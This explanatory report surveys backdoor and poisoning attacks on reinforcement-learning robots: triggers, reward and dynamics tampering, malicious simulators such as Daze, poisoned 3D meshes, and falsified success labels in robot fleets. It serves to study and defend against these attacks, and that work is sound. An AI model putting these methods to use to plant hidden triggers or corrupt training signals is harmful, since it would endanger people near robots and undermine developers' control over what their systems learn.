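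### Rewards only, stored logs and borrowed opponents

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, a workshop paper from the Conference on Robot Learning, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who changes only the rewards in the replay buffer and keeps these changes as small as possible. They argue that changes to stored states and actions leave inconsistencies that a defender could find.

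As in the log-editing attack described earlier, the attacker looks for the smallest reward changes that enforce a target policy. This target policy behaves normally in ordinary states but takes a harmful action when the trigger is present. One neural network estimates the Q-values under the tampered rewards, and another calculates the change to each reward. The attacker updates both networks as new data arrive, without knowing the dynamics or the victim's algorithm.

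This attacker cannot add a patch to the robot's observations during training, so the trigger has to be a state that the robot reaches without help. Zhang and colleagues chose states that a normal policy rarely visits. For the one-legged Hopper, the trigger was a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. They ran each experiment five times in simulation:

| Task | Loss of performance without the trigger | Largest loss with the trigger |
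|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.18% | 82.31% |
| Walker2d | 4.59% | 71.27% |

The last column shows the largest losses, not typical ones. The attack needs more access than its description as a black-box method suggests. The attacker has to train a normal policy first, which requires a copy of the task or a lot of data from it. After deployment, the attacker has to change the angle that the robot reads from its own body, which is harder than putting up a sticker. If the robot can reach the trigger angle naturally, it might also set off the trigger by accident.

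Pessimistic methods for learning from a fixed log tend to resist unusual triggers and extreme actions. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) designs a trigger in which each sensor reading looks normal on its own. The attacker picks a reading that usually rises and falls with others and sets it to a high but valid value, the 95th percentile in the log, while leaving the related readings unchanged. In a wheeled robot, this could be a high forward speed recorded alongside low wheel speeds.

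The harmful action also has to stay close to actions in the log. The attacker starts from the recorded action, changes it slightly to lower its estimated Q-value, then pairs it with a high reward. It poisons up to 5% of the records this way, choosing them by their temporal-difference errors. Zhao and colleagues report high attack success against three offline learners in simulated running, walking and hopping tasks. Their attacker does not interfere with training, but needs the full dataset and must be able to change its states, actions and rewards.

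An attacker may not need access to the victim's data if the victim trains alongside someone else's software. Developers often download pre-trained agents for their own systems to practise with. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a supply-chain attack in which the downloaded agent is malicious. The agent takes only legitimate actions in the shared environment. These actions lead the victim to earn rewards for bad habits, even though the program that computes the rewards works correctly.

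A delivery robot that practises among simulated pedestrians could be exposed in the same way if its developer downloaded the policy that controls the pedestrians. A pedestrian could make a certain gesture and then step aside whenever the robot pushed past, so the robot would arrive sooner and earn a real reward for pushing past. *Fox in the Henhouse* did not test this example, which is an inference from the mechanism. In the paper's tests, the attacker corrupted 3% of the data, attack success peaked at more than 90%, and the victim's returns fell by 80%. Typical success may be lower than that peak.

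An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any influence over rewards, by changing what the robot's actions appear to cause.

### A printed patch on the floor

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, tested backdoors on a physical TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled robot with a forward-facing camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with a laser. The robot had to drive indoors from a fixed starting point to a goal, past stationary obstacles. The policy received an 84-by-84-pixel camera image and 36 distance readings, and produced continuous driving commands.

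These commands passed through the robot's standard control software before reaching the motors. The software limited the robot's speed, smoothed its movements and intervened to avoid collisions. Huang and colleagues left it on during all physical tests, and the attacker could not change it.

The researchers poisoned the policy in simulation. They first trained it normally, then trained it for 200 more rounds to add the backdoor. In each round they selected the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because these influence the policy most. On those steps they added a patch to the lower part of the image, covering about 4% of it. They trained the policy to respond to the patch with a chosen behaviour, which was turning left, turning right, stopping or driving straight at an obstacle.

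The researchers used a diffusion model, a type of network that turns random noise into images, to produce many variations of the patch. They also changed the patches' size, angle, brightness and colour, and covered parts of them, to imitate what a camera would see. For the physical test, they printed one patch and laid it on the floor in front of an obstacle.

They trained three earlier attacks with the same 5% poisoning rate and the same image variations. For policies trained with PPO, the results on the physical robot were as follows:

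| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch | Did what the attacker chose with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | not applicable |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Diffusion-guided patch | 89.1% | 83.5% |

With TRPO, a related learning algorithm, the new attack succeeded in 76.3% of trials and SleeperNets in 11.9%. Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 15% increased the new attack's success rate with PPO to 89.4%, but the robot then reached the goal in only 81.6% of trials without the patch.

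The new attack uses a separate training objective for the triggered steps, which pushes the robot's behaviour directly towards the target without tampering with rewards. Huang and colleagues write that their attacker can only add triggered samples to the training data and cannot change the reward function. But adding an objective requires control of the training program, so the 83.5% applies to an attacker such as a company that trains the policy for someone else. Of the attacks in the table, only SleeperNets, TrojDRL and BadRL rely on false rewards.

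### Why the simulated triggers faded

Huang and colleagues mainly blame the control software, which suppresses abrupt or unsafe commands, an effect they call attenuation. This is plausible, but they report no tests with the software switched off. The software also did not stop the new attack, and in one demonstration the patch made the robot drive forwards into a collision.

Their other explanation concerns perception, and they have more evidence for it. A printed patch changes in appearance with distance, viewing angle and light. The attacker also cannot control the LiDAR readings, which vary between runs and affect the policy's actions. When the researchers replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one, their attack's success fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. Without the simulated changes in size, angle and lighting, it fell to 56.7%. Choosing the poisoned steps at random reduced it to 51.6%,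 so part of the advantage comes from more effective poisoning rather than better triggers.

The continuous driving commands may also have contributed to the poor result. SleeperNets reached 100% attack success in environments with a limited list of actions, and Ma and colleagues found that attacks on continuous control often fail unless the attacker also rewrites the stored actions. SleeperNets changes only states and rewards, so it might have done badly on this task in simulation too. Huang and colleagues do not give simulated success rates for the same policies, so the size of the drop caused by the hardware is unknown.

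The two success rates also measure different things. In the SleeperNets experiments, success was the probability of choosing the target action, calculated for each observation. The TurtleBot3 test was harder because the robot had to carry out the whole behaviour after the control software had processed its commands.

Huang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran. If 83.5% is a simple share of successful trials, they must have run at least 79, the smallest number that can give that percentage. If it is an average over the four behaviours, that minimum does not apply. Even with only 20 trials per attack, the gap between 21.3% and 83.5% would be hard to explain by chance, but smaller gaps, such as the few points between the attacks in how often the robot reached the goal, could easily be noise.

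The paper also does not report the number of training runs. Repeated trials with one policy show how reliably that policy responds to the patch, but a second training run with the same attack could produce a very different policy. In the SleeperNets simulations, TrojDRL's success on a car-racing task averaged 73.0% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.7 percentage points. If Huang and colleagues trained only one policy per attack, the order of the three older attacks in their table could change in a repeat experiment.

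## Can an attacker leave the rewards alone and change what actions do?

An attacker who cannot touch the reward can still distort a Q-value by making an action appear to lead somewhere it does not.

For the delivery robot, squeezing past a person was worth about 1.10 and waiting one step for the gap to widen was worth about 1.14. Suppose an attacker alters the robot's simulator so that the gap takes two steps to widen. Waiting is then worth 2 × 0.95¹², or about 1.08, and the robot learns to squeeze past. Every reward is still correct, so checking the rewards would not reveal the attack.

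### False dynamics compared with false rewards

Rakhsha and colleagues showed how an attacker who knows the environment can make a target policy the best one by changing only the dynamics. The attacker finds the state worth least under the target policy, called the sink state, and makes unwanted actions lead there more often, while leaving the effects of the target actions unchanged.

The corridor used so far has only one state, so the attacker has no other state to send the robot to. Suppose there is also a jam state, where the robot stands among a group of people and gets no reward until they move. The reward is still 1.0 for yielding and 0.6 for pushing past, γ is 0.9, and the attacker wants the robot to push past. In the corridor, always pushing past has a value of 6, and yielding once and then always pushing past has a value of 6.4. The attacker therefore has to lower the value of yielding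 by 0.4.

If a jam lasts one step, the jammed state has a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the attacker has to cause a jam after more than 74% of yields. If it lasts ten steps, the value falls to about 2.1, and causing a jam after about 11% of yields is enough. False transitions have more effect when some states have much lower values than others.

The extended version of the paper compares the two kinds of tampering directly. Let C_r be the cost of changing a reward by 1 and C_p the cost of changing a transition probability by 1. Shifting probability from a state worth V_high to one worth V_low is cheaper than cutting the reward when

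γ × C_r × (V_high − V_low) > 2 × C_p

The 2 appears because the attacker removes probability from one state and adds it to another, and Rakhsha and colleagues count both changes. If a unit of reward and a unit of probability are weighted equally, the left side is about 3.5 for the ten-step jam, so the attacker needs a smaller change to the dynamics than to the reward. For the one-step jam it is 0.54, so cutting the reward is the smaller change. The weights are a modelling choice, as there is no natural way to convert between units of reward and units of probability.

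An attacker who can change only the dynamics cannot always force the target policy, unlike one with unlimited control of the rewards. If every action in every state earns the same reward, no state is worse than another, so the attacker has no sink to use. In a simulated task with four states, Rakhsha and colleagues required the target policy to beat every alternative by a set amount of average reward per step. Attacks on the dynamics became impossible when that amount exceeded 0.85, while attacks on the rewards still worked but needed larger changes.

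Tasks that give a reward only at the end are a better target for this attack. In these tasks, reporting a reward of 0 usually changes nothing. But a state near the goal has a much higher value than one far away, so a false transition that puts the robot farther from the goal can make the movement look bad. This follows from the formula, and Rakhsha and colleagues did not test it on a robot.

Against a no-regret learner, the attacker's average tampering per step tends to zero, for the same reason as with false rewards. In simulation, this attack steered a standard learning algorithm to the target policy, and the average tampering per step fell over time. When the attacker also altered the consequences of the target actions, total tampering grew in proportion to time. The theory covers small tasks with known dynamics, in which every policy eventually visits every state.

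### Swapping the action before it happens

An attacker can also change what an action appears to do by replacing it on its way to the motors.

As in the two-room example, replacing an unwanted action with the target action only makes the two look equally good, so the attacker needs a substitute that is worse than the target. If the corridor robot can also stop and block the way for a reward of 0, the attacker can make it do that whenever it chooses to yield, and pushing past becomes the best choice.

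An attacker who can only swap actions therefore cannot force the robot to do the worst thing available to it. This fits the limited guarantee in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021).

### Hiding which environment the learner is in

A learner that knows how an attacker has altered its environment may be able to undo the change. If it knows that "left" and "right" have been swapped, it can swap them back. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes an attack that still works when the learner knows the attacker's method.

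In the paper's example, an attacker sends probing drones to find out whether a defender has an air defence system with unlimited resources, which the attacker considers 50% likely. Before the probing starts, the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to use air defences throughout, borrowing a system if necessary, or not at all. Because the toss does not depend on what the defender has, the attacker learns nothing from the probes, even if it knows about the coin.

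In reinforcement learning terms, there are several possible environments, and the learner trains in one that the attacker has picked at random. The attacker chooses the probabilities so that the training environment reveals little or nothing about the real one. The paper measures the damage by regret, here the value the learner loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. It proves that

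regret ≥ ε × P

where P is the probability that the best possible guess about the true environment is wrong, and ε is a lower bound on the loss from using any policy other than the best one. With two equally likely environments and no information, P is 0.5.

In a numerical example, the learner moves between three states in a ring by going left, going right or staying. It could be in either of two environments, and the three actions have different effects in the second because their effects have been swapped. If the learner cannot tell which environment it is in, the best it can do is a compromise policy, which loses about 44.3% of the value it would otherwise have had.

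The paper also gives the attacker a budget, which limits the average cost of the attack. Showing the learner the second environment when the first is real costs 1.5, the reverse costs 2, and showing the true environment has no cost. The two environments are equally likely to be real. The damage grows with the budget and reaches its maximum of 44.3% at a budget of 0.711. Always showing the second environment would give the learner no information about which one is real, and would cost 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 on average. The attacker can therefore do the maximum damage while the learner still has a little information.

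The attack is "invincible" only under the paper's assumptions. The learner gets all its information from the corrupted training, and the attack makes it perform badly but does not steer it to a chosen behaviour. A robot that keeps learning after deployment would see the true effects of its actions and could correct its policy, although the paper does not study this.

### Daze, a simulator that takes control away

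Rathbun and colleagues showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that a simulator can plant a backdoor without reading or changing any rewards. In their attack, Daze, the attacker publishes the simulator without knowing what task a developer will train in it.

Without access to the rewards, the attacker cannot pay the robot for the wanted action, and cannot look up which actions usually lead to high rewards. The attack relies instead on something true of almost every task, which is that acting at random is a poor strategy. During training it works as follows:

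1. On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation it returns.
2. If the robot responds with the target action, or something close enough to it, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger. Nothing moves, and the robot chooses its next action as usual.
3. If the robot does anything else, it enters a "dazed" state. For several steps the simulator ignores the robot's commands and carries out random actions, and it marks the observations, for example with added noise.
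4. The robot then regains control.

The number of random steps is a constant k multiplied by the distance between the robot's action and the target action. If the robot chooses from a short list of actions, any wrong action has a distance of 1, so k = 8 means eight random steps. With continuous actions, an action close to the target leads to fewer random steps than one far from it, which helps the learner find the target.

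In the corridor, a robot that picks randomly between yielding and pushing past earns 0.8 per step on average, 0.2 less than it would by yielding. Ignoring the trigger leads to eight such steps, which lowers the robot's discounted reward by about 1.14, to about 8.86. Responding with the target action is worth 10 in the theoretical version of the attack, where the robot loses no reward by doing so. In the practical version, nothing moves for one step, and if that step earns no reward, the value falls to 9, which is still more than 8.86. If the robot lost control for only four steps, ignoring the trigger would be worth about 9.31, and the practical attack would fail.

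During this training, the robot never experiences the consequences of the target action, because the simulator does not move it when it sees the trigger and commands full speed ahead. After deployment, nothing intercepts the command, and the robot drives forward.

### The assumption about random actions

Rathbun and colleagues prove that any optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger is present and is also optimal in the original task. Like the SleeperNets proof, this one applies to an ideal learner.

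The proof assumes that random action is never optimal. More precisely, for any policy that does no better than random choice in some state, there is another policy that beats random choice and has a higher value than the first in every state. A task in which a robot can reach its destination by two equally long routes violates this assumption, because choosing at random where the routes split is as good as any other choice. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in such tasks, provided the dazed robot can reach states where random actions do matter.

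The assumption is reasonable for most robots, since random motor commands rarely help. In practice, though, random actions may do little harm. A robot crossing an empty hall would lose almost nothing by drifting randomly for a few steps, so the learner would have only a weak reason to adopt the target action. Experiments with the simulated one-legged Hopper fit this reasoning. Depending on how often the trigger appeared, the attack succeeded 25% to 40% of the time when k was 1 and 86% to 94% of the time when k was 8.

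### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three standard control tasks and two robot tasks of their own. In Intersection, a wheeled robot must wait for another robot to cross before driving on. In Waiter, a robot must carry a ball on a plate to a table. The attack placed the trigger on 1% of training steps and dazed the robot on a further 0.2% to 2.3%.

They compared Daze with TrojDRL and SleeperNets, the reward-based backdoors described in the previous section, after adapting both to continuous actions. An attack counted as successful on a step if every part of the action was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over five training runs.

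| Simulated task | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Return without trigger, Daze | Return, no poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

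SleeperNets was more successful than Daze on Intersection, but the average return without the trigger fell from 238.4 to 158.6. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that a developer would easily notice the attack. But the returns had a standard deviation of 137.7 across the runs, so the drop may come from one or two bad runs, and the others might have looked normal to a developer.

Daze also lowered the average return by about 5% on Intersection and 11% on Waiter. Both drops are smaller than the variation between poisoned runs, so a developer would probably not notice them.

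In the three standard tasks, the trigger was an extra number added to the robot's observations, which is much easier to recognise than an object in a camera image. The two robot tasks used depth images and a visible trigger, so they are better evidence of what could happen on a real robot. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-based attacks might do better if they were adapted more carefully to continuous actions.

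Reward-based attacks no longer do worse than Daze when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. On four Atari games, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time, and the reward-based SleeperNets succeeded every time. The result also depends on the learning algorithm. Against DQN on Breakout, Daze succeeded only 74.1% of the time at the same 0.3% trigger rate, and 90.1% when the trigger appeared on 1% of steps.

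### The tests on physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues then ran the poisoned policies on physical robots, using two TurtleBot2s for Intersection and a larger Fetch robot with an arm for Waiter. The robots used depth cameras, and the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling. The researchers built the real spaces to closely match the simulated ones and surrounded them with flat walls to keep out background objects.

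Without the foam, the TurtleBot waited for the other robot and then crossed, but when the foam was in view it began to stop, then accelerated and hit the other robot. The Fetch robot normally moved slowly towards the table with the ball balanced on its plate. When the foam was present, it turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

Videos and plots of the robots' speeds, from two runs per task, show that a backdoor planted by a simulator can carry over to a physical robot. Rathbun and colleagues do not report how often this happens, whereas Huang and colleagues give a physical success rate for their printed patch. The 92.3% and 93.2% in the table therefore apply only to simulation.

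Rathbun and colleagues also argue that Daze would be hard to spot. Developers often add noise and random disturbances to a simulator so that the policy will cope with the real world, and an attacker could hide the trigger and the dazed steps among them. They did not test whether developers would notice the attack.

### False shapes in downloaded objects

An attacker may not need to supply the whole simulator. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies the 3D objects that developers download to fill their simulators. Each object has a visual mesh, which determines how it looks, and a simpler collision mesh, which determines how it behaves when touched. The attacker changes only the collision mesh, so the robot learns to grip a shape that does not exist. In simulations with nine household objects, the poisoned policies succeeded 89% of the time on average with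 the false shapes. With the original shapes, their success rate was 56 percentage points lower than that of normally trained policies. The researchers then ran 360 trials with a physical arm and three 3D-printed objects, using known object positions to rule out other errors. Normally trained policies succeeded in 93.33% of trials and poisoned ones in 31.67%. Most of the damage was on a sugar box and a mustard bottle, with much less on a mug. The attack is hard to detect because unaltered collision meshes are also inexact. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, each of four geometric checks missed at least six of the nine poisoned objects. The attack has no trigger and causes failure instead of a chosen behaviour. The researchers say it does not affect policies trained only on real-world data, and they do not expect it to work on tasks without contact, such as navigation.

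### What people can change in a real space

Someone in an office corridor can change the apparent effect of one of a robot's actions by consistently reacting to it, even though they can't change physics or replace the robot's motor commands with random ones. The people around the robot are part of its transition dynamics because their movements help determine the next state.

In the delivery example, a person could move aside promptly when the robot squeezes past but take one step longer to move when it waits. If that delay followed more than about 71% of waits, squeezing past would become the better choice. The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' theory does the same thing, making the unwanted action lead to a worse state and leaving the target action alone. Longer delays, like the ten-step jam, would not need to happen as often.

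People can also move objects or hand them over. If someone gives a robot the cup it is looking for whenever it drives up very close, the robot may credit its approach with a result that the person caused. If someone moves a cup after the robot has put it down properly, the robot may learn that its way of putting things down does not work.

This step from simulators to people is an inference, because none of the experiments described here involved a hostile person and a learning robot. The malicious agent in *Fox in the Henhouse* was software. The closest formal work is on attacks through a second agent. For example, *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies adversarial policies used during training.

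A malicious simulator can respond in the same way on every training step, but a person is present for only some of the robot's encounters, and other people's normal behaviour dilutes the effect. The robot's log of these encounters is accurate, so a defender has no false entries to find. The error is in assuming that other people will behave as the attacker did.

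## Where do robots that learn in deployment get their success signals?

In the best-documented systems that improve physical robots from their own attempts, a human operator usually labels each attempt a success or a failure. Some developers instead use a program that judges the attempt from camera images or sensor readings. Who could falsify the signal depends on which source the system uses. If someone moves a cup after a robot has put it down properly, the robot learns the wrong lesson only if the operator or program then counts the attempt as a failure.

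### How one label marks thousands of actions

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, published a method called RECAP. It improves a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used it to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The method has four steps:

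1. The robots attempt the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts an expert watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds.
3. The value function judges every recorded action. Actions that turned out sufficiently better than expected get the text "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative".
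4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, together with these marks. When the robot works, the software gives the policy the positive mark, so that it produces the kind of action that earned one.

The success label determines the reward at the last step of an attempt, which is 0 if the attempt succeeded and −C, where C is a large constant, if it failed. Every earlier step has a reward of −1. With no discount factor, the total reward still to come is minus the number of steps left for a successful attempt, and lower by C for a failed one. A single label therefore affects this total at every step of the attempt. The robots carry out 50 commands a second and have 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt, so one label can affect 10,000 steps.

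The marks come from the advantage, which Amin and colleagues calculate as follows:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value after those steps − value now

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes leaves a parcel by the lift instead of taking it to the office. C is 200, and the log holds ten attempts in which the robot reached the lift five steps before the attempt ended. If the labels correctly record ten failures, the learned value of the lift is −205. If someone mislabels six of the ten as successes, the average rises to −85.

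The robot took ten steps to get from a junction to the lift. Suppose the junction has a value of −100 and the threshold for a positive mark is 0. With correct labels, the advantage of those steps is −10 − 205 + 100 = −115, so they get a negative mark. With six false labels, it is −10 − 85 + 100 = +5, so all ten attempts get a positive mark for turning towards the lift, including the four whose own labels are correct. With five false labels, the advantage would be −15, and the marks on the turn would all stay negative.

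This example simplifies the method. A neural network does not average ten identical views, and false labels would also shift the value of the junction. But it shows that a false label can affect other attempts, because they share a value function. It also shows that the marks limit the effect of any one label, since a mark can only be positive or negative. A very large false reward could therefore do no more than a moderate one that crosses the threshold.

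Amin and colleagues always mark expert corrections as positive, regardless of the value function. They consider this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. An intruder who took over the remote-control link could therefore insert actions that the system treats as good, whatever label the attempt received. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has tested it.

False labels could also last from one round of training to the next. The researchers start each round from the original pretrained network, which they found useful for avoiding drift, but they train it on all the data collected for the task so far. Restarting would therefore not remove the effect of a false label, which would still be in the data.

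One of the experiments shows how strongly labels alone can redirect a physical robot. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers adopted a stricter definition of success, requiring the collar to be centred and facing up, and collected 600 attempts in each of two rounds, without any expert corrections or new demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time. These labels were all honest and controlled by the researchers, so the experiment does not show how many false labels among honest ones would have a similar effect.

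To measure the success rates in the paper, human raters judged each attempt on several quality criteria, which the researchers combined into one label. Physical Intelligence reports that RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues list the reliance on human labelling, corrections and resetting as a limitation, and would like to automate this work.

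### Sixteen robots that share a policy

RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy and repeats. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT has shortened this cycle. *SOP* (2026) describes its system, in which a fleet of robots continuously sends its experience, including human interventions, to a central learner in the cloud and receives updated policies. The system can work with different learning methods, and its developers ran it with RECAP and with a method that imitates human corrections.

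Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, built on this system to train one policy for 16 two-armed robots. Four restocked groceries, and the other twelve worked in groups of three, making tea, juice or cocktails or packing shoes. The reward is 1 at the last step of a successful attempt and 0 at every other step. An attempt ends when the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time, but Wang and colleagues do not say who or what decides this during online training. They mention trained human evaluators only for the final tests. Operators judge when a robot needs help, and the system stores their corrections like any other actions, without automatically marking them as positive as RECAP does.

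Their learner estimates Q-values with a critic, so the attacks on Q-values described earlier apply to it more directly than to RECAP. The discount factor is 0.9999 per step, with 30 steps a second. A success label at the end of a four-minute task is therefore still worth about 0.49 at the first step. Delaying success by one second lowers that value by only about 0.0015, so one false label adds a reward several hundred times as large as that difference.

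For each situation, a second network learns how the critic's values vary among the recorded actions. The critic learns from a percentile of these values instead of their average. During online learning, the system uses roughly the 90th percentile, or a lower one when the network is uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose this method because an average can hide rare but repeatable successes.

The same method could preserve rare false successes. Suppose the critic gives 85% of the recorded actions in a situation a value of 0.1 and the other 15% a value of 0.9, because someone falsely labelled the attempts containing them as successes. The average is 0.22. Under the published formula, the system would take about the 88th percentile, which is 0.9. If only 10% of the actions had the higher value, it would take 0.1. The critic would also have to be able to tell the falsely labelled actions apart from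 the rest, or it would average their labels with correct labels for similar actions. This calculation is an inference from the method, which the researchers tested only with unpoisoned data.

The learner also gives new experience more weight than old. It starts with 652.5 hours of stored data and collects about 60 hours online, but takes about half of each training batch from each source. If it samples evenly within each source, an hour of online data has over 100 times as much weight as an hour of stored data after the first six hours of robot experience, and about 11 times as much by the end of the run. A false label early in a deployment could therefore have a disproportionately large influence on training.

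The system sends an updated policy to the robots every 50 training steps, and they load it between attempts. In an eight-hour run with 1,604 attempts, a finished attempt became available for training after a median of 41 seconds, and a new policy reached a robot after a median of 38 seconds. This leaves little time for anyone to review a label before it affects training. Because all the robots share the resulting policy, a false label on a tea-making robot could in principle affect the robots that restock groceries.

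Wang and colleagues report an average score of 0.95 across the eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for the policy trained only on demonstrations. The score combines simple success rates for the grocery tasks with partial credit for the longer ones, so it is not quite the 95% success rate given in the paper's summary. AGIBOT reports that in its own earlier experiments with SOP, three hours of the robots' own experience improved performance by about 30%, while 80 more hours of expert data improved it by only about 4%. A few hours of corrupted experience might therefore do considerable harm, although neither AGIBOT nor Wang and colleagues tested this.

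### Ninety-six robots that imitate their own successes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes an approach called Collective Experience Learning, with a larger fleet and a simpler use of the label. Robots pool their attempts to improve a shared policy, which then returns to the fleet. Operators label each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but after an initial phase they provide no further demonstrations or corrections.

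The largest run used 96 two-armed robots that packed a phone and its accessories into a box. They completed 9,834 attempts in one working day of about seven hours. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had not contributed training data. These are the developers' own figures.

This system trains its policy to copy the robots' successful attempts and does not learn a value function or Q-values, so it is closer to imitation learning than to the reinforcement learning described in this report. The label is just as important here, because it determines which attempts the policy copies.

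A success label puts the whole attempt into a store of examples that the policy can imitate. A typical phone-packing attempt has about 3,500 recorded steps, so one false success label would add all of them, including the mistakes. The store keeps only recent successes, so a false example eventually drops out, whereas a false label stays in RECAP's growing dataset.

When an attempt is labelled a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searches the successful attempts for similar moments, comparing camera images and joint positions. It usually selects the ten closest matches and adds a second of recording before and after each one. The policy never copies the actions of the failed attempt, but it trains more often on these successful segments, so it gets more practice at the point where the robot failed.

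A false failure label therefore cannot teach the policy a bad action that is not already in the store. It removes a good example and directs practice to a moment where it was not needed. A false success label is more useful to an attacker who wants the robot to learn a particular behaviour. The researchers did not study either type of false label, so this too is an inference.

The failure labels had a large effect. In a test with 16 robots, the full method reached a success rate of 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search and trained equally on all successful attempts, the rate was 64.2%, below the policy's 79.2% before this phase of training.

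### When a program decides

Operators cannot watch every robot, so some developers train an image classifier to judge success. HIL-SERL, a 2024 method by Luo, Xu and colleagues, established a common way to do this. Before the robot starts learning, a person collects camera images of successful and unsuccessful states, and the classifier is trained to tell them apart. Its yes-or-no output then serves as the reward while the robot learns. People can also take control of the robot to correct it.

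In this recipe, people judge success at the beginning, by labelling a small set of images that defines success for every later attempt. Someone who mislabels some of those images can influence the reward throughout training without returning to the robot. Once training begins, anyone who can make the scene look like a success on camera can also influence the reward.

In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI coding agent writes and tunes the program that checks for success. A person first records a few minutes of successes and failures and sets targets for the program, such as minimum precision, recall and speed.

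In one example, the agent built a check for whether a zip tie was fastened. It used an existing model that finds objects in images, tried different text prompts for it, and adjusted how the program cropped the images and used distance measurements to ignore the background. The check had to return a result within 150 milliseconds. The researchers set aside labelled examples for testing, and the agent could not train on them or change how the score was calculated. But it could study its errors on them, so after many rounds of tuning, the score may overstate how well the check works on new examples.

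In another example, the agent wrote a success check for inserting a pin into a hole. The check used the pin's alignment in the camera image, the insertion depth and the contact force. A person could fake the image with a suitable object or picture, but faking all three measurements would probably require handling the pin or the robot.

*SEES* (2026) uses a language model to write success checks in simulation. Each check is a short program that queries the simulator to test, for instance, whether the robot is grasping the target object. The program has to report success for three steps in a row before the robot gets its reward of 1, so a single momentary reading isn't rewarded. The researchers compare these checks with the official ones by running both on the same recorded attempts. The program can read the exact state of every object in simulation, but on a physical robot it would have to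 estimate that state from sensors, which people nearby can affect.

A general reward model is meant to work on many tasks without a new classifier for each. VLAC (Zhai et al., 2025) compares camera images with a description of the task and estimates how much progress the robot has made and whether it has finished. Robometer is another general reward model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes earlier work by Ghasemipour et al. (2025), in which a model predicted how many steps remained and the researchers used its predictions to build both rewards and success detectors. A fleet of robots could then practise with limited human supervision.

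These models save labour, but a developer who downloads one relies on whoever trained it and on its training data. The task description also becomes part of the reward, so someone who can edit it can change what counts as success. The models can also misjudge an attempt when nobody is interfering.

### Who could influence each signal

The table shows who could influence each type of signal, and how. Its entries are inferences from how the signals work, because none of the developers report testing their systems against people who tried to deceive them. The operator works for the company that trains the robot, site staff work where the robot operates, and a customer is someone the robot serves. A passer-by has no role in the work, and a remote intruder has access only through a network.

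| Signal | Operator | Site staff | Customer | Passer-by | Remote intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's label | Sets it | Can change the scene before the operator judges it | Can do the same where the robot serves customers | Can do the same, but has few chances | Needs access to the labelling software or stored attempts |
| Trained classifier | Chooses and labels the training images | Can change what the camera sees | Can change what the camera sees | Can change what the camera sees while nearby | Needs access to the images, the classifier or the camera feed |
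| General reward model | Chooses the model and writes the task description | Can change what the camera sees | Can change what the camera sees, and perhaps the instruction | Can change what the camera sees while nearby | Could tamper with the model before the developer downloads it |
| Force or position check | Sets the thresholds | Can handle the object or the robot | Can do so if within reach | Can do so if within reach | Needs access to the sensor readings or the program |
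| User feedback | Can filter or override it | Can give it if they use the robot | Sets it | Can give it on an unattended screen | Could use fake or stolen accounts |

The operator's label is the only signal in the table that an employee of the developer sets for each attempt. In the research systems, operators also reset the scene and watch for safety problems, so they are likely to notice someone interfering. They could still mislabel attempts, carelessly or on purpose. Someone on site could also deceive an operator who sees only the result, for example by straightening a badly folded shirt before the operator looks.

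With a classifier or reward model, an employee does not have to judge every attempt, but people near the robot have more influence over the success signal. A passer-by who cannot enter labels in the operator's software may still be able to affect the signal by putting an object in front of the camera. The effect depends on how many attempts the passer-by can reach and whether they know which images the model scores as successful.

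None of the training systems described in this section takes its reward from customers. A delivery service could plausibly do so, as in the earlier example of a recipient who taps "received", and customers would then directly control the label. They would often have a reason to lie, for instance to get a refund for a parcel that did arrive, and would then mark a successful delivery as a failure without meaning to attack the robot.

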